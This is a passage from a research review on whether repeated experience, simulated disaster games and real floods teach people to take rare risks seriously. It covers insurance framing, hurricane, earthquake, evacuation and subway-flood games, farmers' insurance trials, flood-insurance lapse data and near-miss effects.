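In *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015), people chose squares from a coloured grid with a safe area and a risky area. Each safe square usually cost 2 pennies. Each risky square usually cost 1 penny but had a 0.5% chance of costing 200, so the average cost was about the same in both areas. The odds were always shown. In every second round, one group also saw a summary of what had just happened in all 130 squares of each area. Compared with a group that saw only its own results, this group chose the risky area 34% more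 often, and a third group, which saw the result of one random square from each area, chose it 39% more often.

With 130 squares and a 0.5% risk in each, 100 summaries would have shown about 65 disasters, while a participant who chose the risky area in all 200 rounds would have expected to suffer one. Under the small-samples account from the models of learning, people who had seen so many disasters should have been more cautious. Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people instead noticed how often the risky area did better, as it did in nearly every square of nearly every summary. People were slightly more careful in the round after a summary that included a disaster, but two disasters had no more effect than one.

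This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The effect was clear in the first experiment (89 participants), but the increases in the next two (93 and 70 participants) were smaller and only marginally significant. In one of those two, summaries still seemed to push people towards the risky area even though it was about 25% worse on average than the safe one. These experiments give organisers no reason to think that lists of past outcomes will make people careful, although, taken with the failed replication of the village result, they do not establish that such lists make people reckless.

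### One per cent a year, or 26% in 30 years

Restating the odds over a longer period worked better. A 1% annual risk of a flood can be given as a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, gave some people the annual figure and others the 30-year figure. In each of 15 rounds, participants then chose between paying a premium and taking a 1% chance of a loss 100 times as large, so neither choice was better on average. After each round, everyone learned whether the loss had occurred, and for some groups the researchers had set when it would occur.

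| Experiment | Insured at the start, given the annual figure | Extra insured when given the 30-year figure | Change per quiet round, given the annual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 58.4% | 11.7 points | −1.0 point |
| Flood insurance | 62.2% | 15.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Flood insurance, losses carried forward | 55.5% | 12.5 points | No clear change |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone counties | 72.0% | 5.7 points | −0.5 points |

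The benefit of the 30-year figure generally survived feedback. It did not shrink significantly over quiet rounds in any of the four experiments. The one clear exception was in the experiment with residents of flood-prone counties. In the round right after a loss, people with the 30-year figure were about 2 points less likely to insure than people with the annual figure, but the advantage later returned.

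In the first three experiments, people with the annual figure were 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to insure in the round after an early loss, the opposite of what Shafran found. They may have felt that a second loss was unlikely so soon after the first, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. But in the abstract gamble, a loss late in the game made people about 6 percentage points more likely to insure, so the fallacy cannot fully explain how people responded to losses.

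The 30-year figure may raise insurance by helping people understand the risk, or just by giving them a bigger number. In a further experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues found that a 5% chance over five years raised insurance about as much as an 87% chance over 200 years, so people did not simply respond more to larger numbers. In another, which held the period fixed, people insured more when the probability was higher. The effect was weaker over 200 years than over 10, which suggests that people took some account of the period, though the difference was clear at only one of the probabilities tested. When residents of flood-prone counties saw both the annual and the 30-year figures, the share who insured seemed to fall between the shares for each figure alone. Giving both would probably be the fairest choice for a drill organiser, though it would lose some of the extra protection.

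The experiment also made it easy for the message to keep its effect. The 30-year figure had to influence choices for only 15 rounds, which took a few minutes, and only about one participant in 100 played for real money. The effect would be much harder to sustain in a homeowner who hears the figure once and then has ten dry years.

### When someone else gains from the risk

In all of these experiments, people gambled only with their own money. Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth (2025), in *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games*, added a second player who gained when the first one took the risk. In each of 60 rounds, the first player could stay out and get nothing, or go in. The result of going in depended on the second player, who chose at the same time between two options. Under one, the first player lost 5 points for certain. Under the other, the first player had a 90% chance of winning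 5 points and a 10% chance of losing 100, an average loss of 5.5. Going in therefore lost points on average whatever the second player did, and a full description of the game stayed on the screen.

First players in 39 pairs went in 63% of the time and lost 3.9 points on average when they did. The rate hardly changed over the 60 rounds. Even in the round after seeing a loss of 100, they went in 67% of the time. Second players offered the gamble in half of the early rounds and about two-thirds of the last ones. Offering it earned them slightly fewer points, but they apparently did so because it kept the first player in the game.

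Boredom or generosity could also explain why people went in, since staying out was dull and left the other player with a loss. To check, Plonsky and colleagues ran a version in which the gamble usually lost a little but occasionally won 100 points. It was slightly better on average than the original gamble, and staying out was just as dull and just as bad for the other player. First players in this version went in only 32% of the time. Underweighting explains the difference, because it makes a gamble with a rare disaster look better than it is and one with a rare prize look worse. The researchers still think some generosity was involved, because people went in more often in both versions than underweighting alone would predict.

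The result matters for organisations because the person who accepts a rare risk often deals with someone who benefits from it. A contractor may learn, without intending to deceive, which offers keep a client from leaving. More experience would then improve how the contractor presents the risk but not how well the client judges it.

### What quiet rounds do to caution

These experiments give little support to the claim that people choose worse about a rare risk when they choose only once. In Royal's experiment, the most direct test, the same people were more cautious in one-shot choices than in repeated ones. That caution was not necessarily better, because most of them faced overpriced insurance. The village game and the two-player game are better evidence about the quality of people's choices, because the risky option was clearly inferior in the costlier half of the village game and throughout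 the two-player game. Many rounds of feedback did not teach people to avoid it. But neither game included a group that chose only once, so they don't show that repetition caused the mistake.

Quiet rounds don't always make people less cautious, either. In the abstract gamble that Chaudhry and colleagues ran, the share of people who paid for protection fell by about 1 percentage point per quiet round, or about 14 points by the end. In the experiment with residents of flood-prone counties, it fell by about half as much, and in the other two experiments it barely changed. All four experiments used the same 1% risk and the same number of rounds, so the difference must come from the participants or from how the researchers presented the choice.

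Organisers who let people play through many uneventful years at the true odds should therefore expect caution to stay the same or fall. Caution did rise among Royal's students with the riskier properties, but they faced a disaster about once every seven years.

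## Experiments in which people replay a simulated disaster

In experiments on repeated choice, participants usually just press a button and see a number that stands for the disaster. A few researchers have built games that are closer to a drill, in which a hurricane moves towards the player's house or water rises in a subway tunnel, and have had the same people play several times. Their results are direct evidence on whether replaying a simulated disaster makes people better at dealing with it than playing once.

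### Three hurricane seasons

Meyer gave 203 students and university staff a house worth $50,000 in game money and had them play through three hurricane seasons in a fictional country. In each 20-week season, 10 to 14 storms formed at sea and crossed a map, and players could pause a storm while they decided what to spend. Boarding up the house cost $100 for every 10% of the damage it would prevent, up to 50%. Evacuating cost $2,500 and, in this game, prevented all the damage. Both measures lasted for only one storm. Everyone received $10 in real money, and three players chosen at random could earn up to $50 more, depending on how they had done.

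Suppose a storm would do $10,000 of damage to an unprotected house, a fifth of its value. Boarding up to the limit costs $500 and leaves $5,000 of damage, for a total of $5,500, while evacuating brings the total to $2,500. Evacuating is better whenever a storm would destroy more than 8% of the value of an unprotected house. About half the storms (52%) came close enough to do damage, and full protection was best for 86% of those.

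In the first season, players bought full protection in only 33% of the cases where it was the best choice. By the third season, this had risen to 50%. Needless spending on protection against harmless storms fell slightly, from 14% of cases to 10%, so players had not simply become more cautious. But in the third season, protection and damage together still cost them 186% more per storm than the best policy would have, down from 274% more in the first.

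Protection against dangerous storms rose during the first season, fell at the start of the second and then rose again. There was no drop at the start of the third. Meyer points out that storms grew stronger as each season went on, as they do in the Atlantic, so players had good reason to expect the early ones to be milder. But they failed to see that even a mild hurricane was worth full protection. Skill decay probably doesn't explain the drop in the second season, since players completed all the seasons in a single sitting.

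Past losses had a more limited influence on these decisions than the storm shutter model suggests. After allowing for each storm's strength and distance and for how worried players were, Meyer found no clear link between earlier losses and whether players bought any protection. But players who did buy protection bought more if the last storm had done more damage, and damage from the storm before that had a similar but weaker effect.

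Avoided losses had no such effect. After every storm, the screen showed players both the damage they had suffered and the damage they would have suffered without protection. But players who had just saved $10,000 by evacuating treated the next storm much like players whom the last storm had missed. This is discouraging for drill organisers who hope to overcome hidden feedback by showing people the losses they avoided. However, every player saw this display, so we can't know whether they would have protected themselves even less without it. A figure on a screen may also be a weaker reminder than seeing a wrecked house in person.

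Players bought slightly less protection against the next storm after a near miss, in which a storm of the highest category passed too far away to do much harm. Near misses by storms of lower categories had no clear effect. In the village game, near misses increased protection, perhaps because they destroyed neighbours' houses and were harder to dismiss as false alarms.

### Protection that stays in place

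In a second study, Meyer let 130 new players buy protection that lasted. In the game, each player lived in three houses in turn, for two years each. Shutters and roof bracing could prevent up to half of all damage for as long as the player owned the house. Supplies and trimmed trees could prevent the other half, but players had to buy them again every year. They also had to decide before they knew whether a storm would form that week. At the game's prices, the best policy was to buy everything immediately.

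By the last year in the third house, average protection was above 80%. In the first study, it had never stayed above 65% in the cases where full protection was best. But players were still slow to learn. When the seasonal half of their protection ran out, they built it up again only as the new season's storms arrived. As before, they bought more after a loss.

Much of the improvement over the first study may have come simply from the protection lasting. Players who bought shutters when frightened still had them after the fear wore off. In the first study, a player who relaxed for one storm had no protection against it. The comparison is loose, because the studies also differed in other ways, including their prices and the timing of decisions. Still, if people's caution rises and falls with their latest loss, a drill may do more good by getting them to make a lasting purchase that day than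 by trying to keep them worried. Meyer also suggests, though neither study tested it, starting players with full protection and offering them a refund for giving it up, because people tend to stay with a default.

### Earthquakes and unhelpful neighbours

Players in the hurricane games knew how well their protection worked, but people preparing for a real disaster often don't, and replays may then teach them very little. *Risk Analysis for Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, Meyer and Van den Bulte, 2004) describes a game in which 109 students each owned a $40,000 house in an earthquake zone and had $10,000 in cash. They could leave the cash to earn interest or spend it on strengthening the house, from the foundations to the chimney. They played in small groups for three ten-minute rounds, with about five earthquakes in each, and could see their neighbours' purchases and damage.

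An earthquake did (1 − *PE*) times the damage it would have done to an unprotected house, where *P* is the share of the possible improvements the player had bought and *E* is how well improvements worked. In half the games, *E* was 1, so a fully improved house suffered no damage. In the other half, *E* was 0.1, so full improvements prevented only a tenth of the damage. The best policy was to buy every improvement when *E* was 1 and none when it was 0.1, but players did not know which value applied to their game.

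Average protection stayed between about 25% and 65% in both kinds of game, and was higher where protection hardly worked. Players did not correct this over three rounds. Kunreuther and colleagues think that players misread the damage. Players with ineffective improvements saw their houses badly damaged and concluded that they had not bought enough, while those with effective improvements saw little damage and concluded that the earthquakes were mild. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the averages and did not report a significance test of the difference.

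Players had the information to avoid the mistake. If an earthquake would do $10,000 of damage to an unprotected house, a house with half the improvements suffers $5,000 of damage when they work well and $9,500 when they don't. The game included charts of the damage to an unprotected house for each earthquake strength and distance, so a careful player could have worked out whether the improvements worked well after a single earthquake. Checking the damage to a fully improved house would have been easier, but players rarely bought every improvement, and nobody did in the first round.

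Meyer and Kunreuther's unpublished manuscript *An Experimental Analysis of Learning from Experience about Natural-Hazards* (2005) reports two experiments with this kind of game, one of which is probably the one already described. Players again kept buying protection that did nothing and bought too little of the kind that worked. Copying their neighbours' spending and giving up on learning too early seemed to hold them back. Copying made little sense here because the neighbours knew no more than the players did.

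People who do much the same thing every time therefore gain little from replaying a disaster. Organisers could avoid this problem by choosing what changes between runs. For instance, a team could go through the same scenario once with a backup system and once without it, and compare the damage. Most of the students never made this comparison on their own.

### Whom to believe in an evacuation

The hurricane and earthquake games were mainly about spending. Shirado (2022), in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, studied a situation closer to an emergency response, in which people had about a minute to decide whether to leave. Groups of about 16 people played online for four rounds. Each player started a round with $1. Evacuating cost 50 cents, and players who had not evacuated when a disaster struck lost the whole dollar. Players who were not hit by a disaster also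 earned 5 cents for every other player who had made the right choice.

One player in each group, the informant, knew in advance whether a disaster was coming. The others knew that somebody had this information but not who. In some groups, players could not communicate. In others, they could press a "Safe" or "Danger" button that certain other players would see. In a third type of group, they could also change whose signals they saw between rounds, after learning how those people had done. The experiment had 2,786 participants, about 1,900 of them in the main comparison of these three types of group. A disaster struck in exactly half of the rounds.

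| Group | Evacuated in round 1, no disaster coming | Evacuated in round 1, disaster coming | Rise in necessary evacuations over the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23% | 23% | 22 points |
| Fixed network | 8% | 21% | 33 points |
| Network that players could change | 11% | 19% | 47 points |

In the first round, about 80% of players failed to evacuate when a disaster was coming, but this was more reasonable than it looks. People playing alone left at the same rate whether or not there was danger, as expected, since almost none of them had information about it. Nobody had told them the odds either. Given the payments, staying was the better bet for anyone who thought the chance of a disaster was below roughly a third, and a reasonable person could have thought so.

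People may also have been more careless because they knew that they would play again. Shirado suggests that with so little money at stake, players might have found it easy to take a risk in the first of several rounds. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) offers some support for this. It analyses a single-round game with very similar rules, in which 57% of uninformed people playing alone did not evacuate, compared with 77% in the first round here. This is weak evidence, because the people and conditions may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that people play the first round of a longer game as they would play a single-round game.

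People playing alone received no warnings, so their 22-point improvement must have come from expecting disasters more or becoming more willing to pay to escape them, not from reading warnings better. Either change often helped them, because in half the sessions the outcome was the same in all four rounds.

People in networks had more to learn. In the first round, false "Safe" signals drowned out true warnings. By the fourth round, players who had been through disasters were more likely to pass on warnings and act on them, and true warnings spread further than false ones. When players could choose whose signals they saw, they started following 78% of the people offered to them who had just made the right choice, but only 51% of those who had not. The informants therefore gained followers. Only groups with this choice improved on necessary evacuations by significantly more than people playing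 alone. Their needless evacuations did not clearly change over the game, so they had not simply become more prone to evacuate. At the end of the game, roughly a third of them still stayed put when a disaster was coming.

Two further tests show how much of this learning depended on the particular group. In one, the informant changed every round, and players improved less. When the informant stayed the same, part of what players learned was who knew the truth, which is no longer useful once the informant changes. In the other test, Shirado copied the networks that experienced groups had built, with informants at the centre, and filled them with 567 newcomers. These newcomers did no better in a disaster than other first-time players.

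An emergency team could face both problems. Its members might learn over several drills to listen to one well-informed engineer, then not know whom to believe when she is on holiday. A new team given the contact list might do no better, since the list would not make its members quicker to act on a warning.

### Getting better and then getting worse

Four rounds are too few to show whether improvement lasts. In *Computational Modeling of Human Adaptation in Urban Infrastructure Management under Extreme Conditions* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 51 people with no professional experience played ten episodes as dispatchers on a flooding subway line. They could see the water level at two stations but not on the track between them. Each episode lasted up to ten rounds. In each round, players had 20 seconds to estimate the hidden level and decide whether to let a train through, and then they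 saw the true level. They lost 10 points if they held the train back and 50 if it got trapped in the flood, which also ended the episode.

| Episode | Average error in estimating the water | Players who trapped a train (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20–24 |
| 6 | 22% | 30 |
| 7 | 27% | 44 |
| 10 | 23% | 22 |

(The paper gives slightly higher counts of trapped trains in another passage, but with the same pattern.)

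Lou and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which players learned how the water behaved, became overconfident and took more risks until most of them trapped a train, and then became too cautious. In episodes 7 and 8, players overestimated the water more than in episode 6. The share of decisions in which they chose the option with the better average score fell from 49% in episode 5 to 37% in episode 8, then recovered to 45% by the end. The researchers also ran a computer model that learned from remembered cases and faced the same water levels as the players. Its errors kept falling in episode 7, which the researchers take as a sign that shock had distorted people's judgement.

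The timing only partly fits this explanation. A trapped train ended the episode, so any player who trapped one in episode 7 had already made all her estimates for that episode. The overestimates in episode 7 therefore cannot have been a reaction to its 44 trapped trains, although they might have been a reaction to the 30 in episode 6. The overestimates in episode 8 fit the explanation better. Overconfidence is also a guess, because the researchers inferred it from the rise in trapped trains and did not measure players' confidence. Unusually difficult floods in episode 7 might have trapped more trains however confident the players were, and there was no comparison group that could rule this out.

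By the end, players had become better at estimating the water, but they trapped about as many trains as they had at the start. Even in their best episode, they made the better choice only 49% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. This matters to drill organisers because players would have passed a test of their estimates alone after episode 6, just before most of them trapped a train.

### Does a single play teach too little?

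The hurricane and evacuation games support fairly well the claim that a single play teaches too little. People did poorly at first, and those who played again improved. But their improvement was far from complete, which is evidence against the idea that two or three replays are enough.

But a single play can teach something. Players of the hurricane game increased their protection during a single play, which lasted one season. *After the virtual flood* provides better evidence because it had a control group. People who experienced one simulated flood in virtual reality invested significantly more in protection in a later game than people who had not. Their investment seemed to fall over the next four weeks, but the fall was not statistically significant. The experiment measured spending on protection, so it doesn't show whether one virtual flood would help anyone respond to a real one.

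There is also some doubt about what players learned from replays. Anyone playing a new game has to learn what the buttons do and how the prices work, and will do better the second time for that reason alone. Shirado reduced this problem by giving everyone two practice rounds and a test of the rules. In the hurricane game, learning the buttons and prices may explain part of the improvement from 33% to 50%. None of the experiments with replays checked for this by giving experienced players a different disaster.

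Replays did not always help. They did not correct players' spending in the earthquake game or reduce the number of trapped trains on the subway. Unclear feedback may explain the failure in the earthquake game, where players had to work out for themselves whether their protection had done any good. Players in the evacuation game learned after every round whether they had chosen correctly. But the subway players also got clear feedback, and they still made poor decisions after ten episodes. Good feedback may be necessary for learning from replays, but it does not seem to be enough.

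### Frequent disasters and rare ones

All of these games packed their disasters close together. The hurricane players faced about six dangerous storms a season, and the earthquake players faced about five earthquakes in ten minutes. Someone who lives with a 1% annual risk would wait 600 years, on average, to see six disasters. The games therefore test what replays teach reasonably well, but they are not a good way to study how people learn about rare disasters.

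The hurricane players spent too little on protection even though they faced a dangerous storm every few weeks of game time, so a shortage of disasters cannot have been the main reason. Meyer suggests that they gave more weight to the cost of protection because it was certain and immediate, while the damage was uncertain and would come later, even if only by a few seconds. If so, adding more disasters to a drill would not solve the problem.

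In other respects, frequent disasters probably make the games look more effective than they are. In *Experience in a Climate Simulator*, Choudhary and Dutt (2021) had 160 people in India make decisions over 36 simulated years. They could pay to make climate disasters less likely and buy insurance against the losses. People who saw the results of their decisions spent more on prevention than those who didn't. Among those who saw results, people who faced a higher chance of disaster spent more on both prevention and insurance. Royal found a similar pattern. A replay with a disaster in every other round may therefore encourage much more protection than one with realistic odds.

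A brief literature search found no study that randomly assigned people to different numbers of replays and then tested them on a new and rare disaster. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, a review of professional exercises for emergencies with many casualties, could not establish whether more exercises produce more learning, and recommends comparing repeated sessions with single ones. *A Serious Game for Training Civil Participation in Flood Crisis Management* (2026) presents a new training game for the public. It notes that the training is worthwhile only if its effects last until a flood comes, and leaves the comparison with physical drills to future work.

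Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could assign people to play a hurricane game once, twice or four times, and have another group spend the same time on an unrelated game with the same controls. A few weeks later, everyone would play a long quiet period that ended in an unfamiliar disaster, such as a chemical leak. The researchers would separately measure how likely players thought a disaster was, how much they spent on protection and how well they responded.

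An experiment with about 130 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the first and third hurricane seasons, when people chose full protection 33% and 50% of the time. This assumes one decision per person and the usual 5% significance threshold. The benefit would probably be smaller for a new disaster, and detecting a difference half as large would take about 500 people in each group. Four groups of that size would total 2,000 people, fewer than Shirado recruited.

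## Field evidence from households and organisations

Players in the hurricane and earthquake games spent game money on imaginary houses, so they may have learned to protect those houses without doing anything about their own. Cai and Song (2017), in *Do disaster experience and knowledge affect insurance take-up decisions?*, tested whether a simulated disaster changes a real decision. They recruited 885 rice-farming households in Jiangxi, in southern China, led some of them through ten years of simulated weather, and later returned to offer all of them a real insurance policy.

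### Simulated disasters and real insurance

The policy was new, and the government paid 70% of its price. A farmer with 10 mu (about 1.65 acres), close to the study average, paid 36 yuan (about $5) a season. If bad weather destroyed 40% of the crop, the policy paid 800 yuan. The local weather station estimated the chance of a disaster at about 10%, so the expected payout was about 80 yuan, more than twice what the farmer paid.

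Cai and Song assigned households to groups at random. Every household got a leaflet and a short explanation of the insurance policy, and some got nothing more. Others also watched an interviewer work out what they would earn over ten years, with and without insurance, if up to three disasters struck. The rest played a ten-round game. In each round, the farmer said whether to insure, drew one card from a deck of ten, and worked out the year's income with the interviewer. Each deck had one or two disaster cards. Players had no money at stake, since everyone received the same flat fee. The interviewers returned one or three days later to ask for a decision on the real policy.

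| What the household received | Bought the real policy | Adjusted difference from the leaflet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 19.8% | – |
| Leaflet and calculation | 24.7% | +2.4 points (not significant) |
| Leaflet and game | 32.3% | +9.1 points |

The game raised purchases by 9.1 percentage points from a base rate of about 20%, a 46% increase (95% confidence interval about 1 to 17 points). Players heard the same advice at the end as the households that saw the calculation, so Cai and Song conclude that the simulated experience made the difference. However, the gap between the game and the calculation was not itself significant (p = 0.13), which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. The effect was also clear only for the deck with two disaster cards, which showed twice the true risk. The accurate deck, with one card, raised purchases by 4.7 points, which could easily have been chance.

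Farmers drew their disasters at random, which provides better evidence. Each extra disaster in the last five rounds raised real insurance purchases by 7 percentage points, while disasters in the first five had no clear effect. Cai and Song think late disasters were more prominent in farmers' minds, since farmers were unlikely to have forgotten the early rounds within three days. An organiser could use this effect by putting the disaster near the end of a drill. But the order of the cards had no connection to the real weather, so farmers who drew a late disaster had no better reason to buy insurance than anyone else.

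The effect of a disaster in the game also depended on whether the farmer had insured in that round. A disaster in an uninsured round was associated with a 5.4-point rise in real insurance purchases, and an uninsured round without a disaster with a 1.6-point fall. A disaster in an insured round made almost no difference, even though the game's policy covered only a fifth of the loss. Farmers chose when to insure, so some of the differences between insured and uninsured rounds may reflect differences between farmers. But chance alone determined which uninsured rounds had a disaster. Farmers seem to have learned more from going without insurance and regretting it than from having it when they needed it, much as one would expect from hidden feedback.

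An appendix to Cai and Song's working paper of the same title (2016) reports that farmers who drew a disaster in the first round insured more often for the rest of the game. But they were about 13 percentage points less likely to buy the real policy, though this estimate was only marginally significant. An experiment that measures only behaviour inside a game, as the hurricane experiments did, might therefore get even the direction of the effect on later behaviour wrong.

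### Knowing the odds and buying the policy

The game changed spending without making farmers think disasters were more likely. Farmers who had not played put the chance of a disaster next year at about 23%, more than twice the true figure, and those who had played put it about 1.5 percentage points lower. A disaster in the last round raised a player's estimate by about 4 points. But a rise of that size would add less than 1 point to purchases, judging by how purchases varied with beliefs among farmers who had not played.

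At a 23% risk, the policy would have looked like an even better deal than it was, but four in five farmers who received only the leaflet turned it down, so underestimating the risk cannot have been the main obstacle. Distrust of the insurance company may have mattered more. Farmers who said they trusted the company were much more likely to buy, as were those who had received a payout from another policy, though neither comparison was randomised.

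Cai and Song also told some households the true probability. Among households that had neither played the game nor seen the calculation, this raised purchases by almost 30 percentage points, far more than the game did. This is surprising because the true probability was lower than most farmers believed. Cai and Song suggest that learning it made farmers more certain of what the policy was worth. It may also have made the interviewers seem more open, which would matter if farmers distrusted the company.

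This is the least certain of the main results. Only the last of the experiment's three waves included the information, and only 52 households in that wave had neither the game nor the calculation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 points. Across all 816 households in the main analysis, hearing the true probability was associated with a non-significant rise of only 4 points.

Playing the game and being told the true probability also seemed to work less well together than separately. Farmers who knew the real odds may have dismissed a game in which disasters happened too often, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A drill organiser who states the base rate and then stages a disaster could face the same problem. The organiser might avoid it by telling participants that the staged disaster is for practising the response and doesn't show how often disasters happen.

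Two limits matter more for drills. The farmers decided within three days, while they had a subsidised offer, so the experiment does not show whether the game would have influenced them a season later. Neighbours could also talk to each other during those days, which may have reduced the measured difference between the groups.

The other limit is that buying more insurance is not always better. Cai and Song caution that their game increased purchases whatever the policy's price or quality. Without the subsidy, the same policy would have cost 120 yuan, while the expected payout for a 40% crop loss would still have been 80 yuan, so a farmer who cared only about average income should have refused it. Cai and Song estimate that about 59% of these farmers would have bought at the subsidised price if they had followed a standard model of risk aversion, so here the game probably moved people in the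 right direction. If organisers counted only sales, a drill that led people to buy an overpriced safety product would look just as successful.

### Insurance after a real flood

Real floods also make people buy insurance, and American records show the effect wearing off over time. Ordinary US home insurance excludes floods, so owners who want cover buy a separate annual policy from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the number of these policies in each community from 1990 to 2007 with floods that the president declared disasters.

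The number of policies per person showed no trend before a flood. It was 8% above its pre-flood level in the year of the flood and 9% above it the year after, then declined steadily until no clear effect remained after nine years. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) found a similar temporary rise in Georgia between 1978 and 2010.

Floods very likely caused the increase in insurance. Once Gallagher accounts for fixed differences between communities and yearly changes in each state, the timing of a flood is close to random. The programme does not charge households more for having flooded, so a change in price cannot explain the increase. Some victims must buy insurance as a condition of federal aid, so part of the increase may not reflect learning.

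That condition would not explain why people who had not been flooded also bought more insurance. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, policies rose by about 3%, a third as much as in flooded communities. Once Gallagher accounted for shared television markets, living close to the flood made little difference, except in the nearest counties. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere.

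The effect of television shows that people can react to a disaster they have only watched, which is encouraging for drills. But viewers did not react more strongly when the flooded county had a flood history like their own. They seem to have responded to the news without considering how relevant the flood was to their own risk. Players in the village game showed no such reaction to disasters elsewhere.

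A second flood produced the same rise and decline in insurance policies as the first. This is the closest household data come to a test of repeated experience, and it gives no sign that repeated disasters make protection last. The comparison is imperfect because some residents in the second flood had not been through the first. Gallagher had only the number of policies in each community and could not follow individual households.

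The 46% increase from the farmers' game does not show that the game is more powerful than a real flood, for which Gallagher found a 9% increase, because the two studies measured different groups. Cai and Song sent someone to each farmer's door with a cheap new policy. Gallagher counted policies across whole towns, where many homes had stayed dry and some owners were already insured.

### How long people keep a policy

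*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked individual new policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that half lapsed within two to four years.

| Year of purchase | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 841,000 | 73% | 49% | 39% |
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% |
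| 2005 | 849,000 | 76% | 63% | 53% |
| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| 2007 | 974,000 | 74% | 58% | – |

In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the total number of flood policies in force grew by 14.3%, compared with at most 4% in other years. People who bought in a fright that year kept their insurance about as long as those who bought in 2007. The lapse after a disaster may therefore have little to do with fear wearing off, and may mostly reflect how long people keep flood insurance in general.

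Some of these people had moved house, which ends a policy. The typical household stayed in its home for five or six years, and about 16% of Americans moved in any one year. Between 22% and 33% of new policies lapsed in their first year, so moving explains a good part of the lapses but probably not all of them.

People in high-risk zones did not keep their flood insurance noticeably longer than people elsewhere, even though many had mortgages that required it. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that banks often check for a policy when they issue the loan but fail to check again.

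How long people kept their policies did vary with the size of their loss. People who made a small claim in their first year, for less than 10% of their cover, kept their policies longer than those who made no claim. People who claimed more than 75% dropped theirs sooner. They may have wrongly thought that another flood was unlikely so soon, or their house may no longer have been fit to live in. The data are correlational and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

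Resources' *Who holds on to their flood insurance* gives a more hopeful figure, with close to 30% of single-family policies in force in 2012 more than six years old. The figures are compatible because a count of current policies includes long-standing customers who joined over many years but leaves out people who bought and soon cancelled. A minority of customers therefore keep their flood insurance for years, while many others soon drop it.

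### Is it irrational to let a policy lapse?

Gallagher argues that flood insurance purchases rise too much after a flood, and fall back too quickly, for homeowners to be fully informed and rational. Most American communities have decades of flood records, so one more flood adds very little information. Gallagher simulated homeowners who applied Bayesian updating to records going back to 1958. Their estimates of flood risk rose less after a flood than actual purchases did, and fell more slowly.

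However, a newcomer may reason well from much less information. Suppose two neighbours start with the same estimate of the annual flood risk, 10%, and give it as much weight as ten years of records. One has also seen five floods in 50 years, so her estimate is still 10%. If a flood comes next year, it rises to 11.5%. The other has just arrived and doesn't know the town's history, so the same flood raises his estimate to 18%. After ten more years without a flood, both estimates are back to about 10%. The newcomer's estimate rises and falls much as insurance purchases do, even though he has correctly used everything he knows.

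A newcomer could look up the town's flood history but may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the effort. Gallagher found that a model in which people counted only the floods since they arrived could match the pattern. Flood insurance purchases also declined faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, than in shrinking ones. But counties with more people moving in did not show the larger rise we would expect if this explanation were right, so the evidence is mixed.

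The alternative is that long-standing residents forget, or judge the risk by how easily they can recall a flood. The best-fitting models in Gallagher (2014) usually gave older floods less weight, which fits both forgetting and ignorance. The paper contrasts the floods with a cluster of cancer cases in which people seemed to use all the evidence. The cancer cases occurred within three years, whereas the floods were spread over decades. People may therefore be able to learn correctly from rare events if the events come close enough together, which a simulation can arrange.

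Households may also have good financial reasons to let their flood insurance lapse. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues point out that a household on a tight budget may have to choose between flood insurance and other kinds of protection. According to Gallagher, most homeowners paid 30–40% more than their expected damage, to cover the cost of running the programme. People might gladly pay that for protection from ruin, though those with large savings might not.

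The remedy depends partly on which explanation is right. If newcomers lack information, the town could tell them about past floods when they arrive. If residents know about the floods but stop thinking about them, another leaflet would probably do little. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose insurance policies that last for several years and stay with the house when it is sold. These could help in either case, because nobody would have to remember the flood every year. But they would also keep some people insured who had good reason to drop their coverage, unless owners could easily opt out.

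### When a near miss reassures people

A town that escapes a flood by luck has more information than a town where nothing happened, but people may use that information badly. Dillon and Tinsley tested this by describing a project manager to students and to NASA employees and contractors. The manager's decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss that only luck kept from becoming a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley see this as a missed opportunity, because nobody holds the manager to account for a decision that could have ended in disaster.

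In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Those who knew of earlier near misses chose the riskier one more often. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The Chinese farmers changed in the opposite direction, becoming more careful without thinking that disasters were more likely. Asking either group to estimate the odds would not have revealed the change in how careful they were.

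People in the manager experiment made a clear mistake if they were judging how well someone decided, because the result depended on luck. The riskier choices are harder to judge, because a system that survives many threats may be robust, and someone who knows little about it should feel safer after seeing it survive. This justifies the riskier choices less well when people's own estimates of the risk have not changed.

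Professional experience does not seem to prevent the problem. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies in which both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods and hurricanes. Pilots may make a similar mistake. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports evidence that they judge past decisions partly by their outcomes.

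### When a near miss works as a warning

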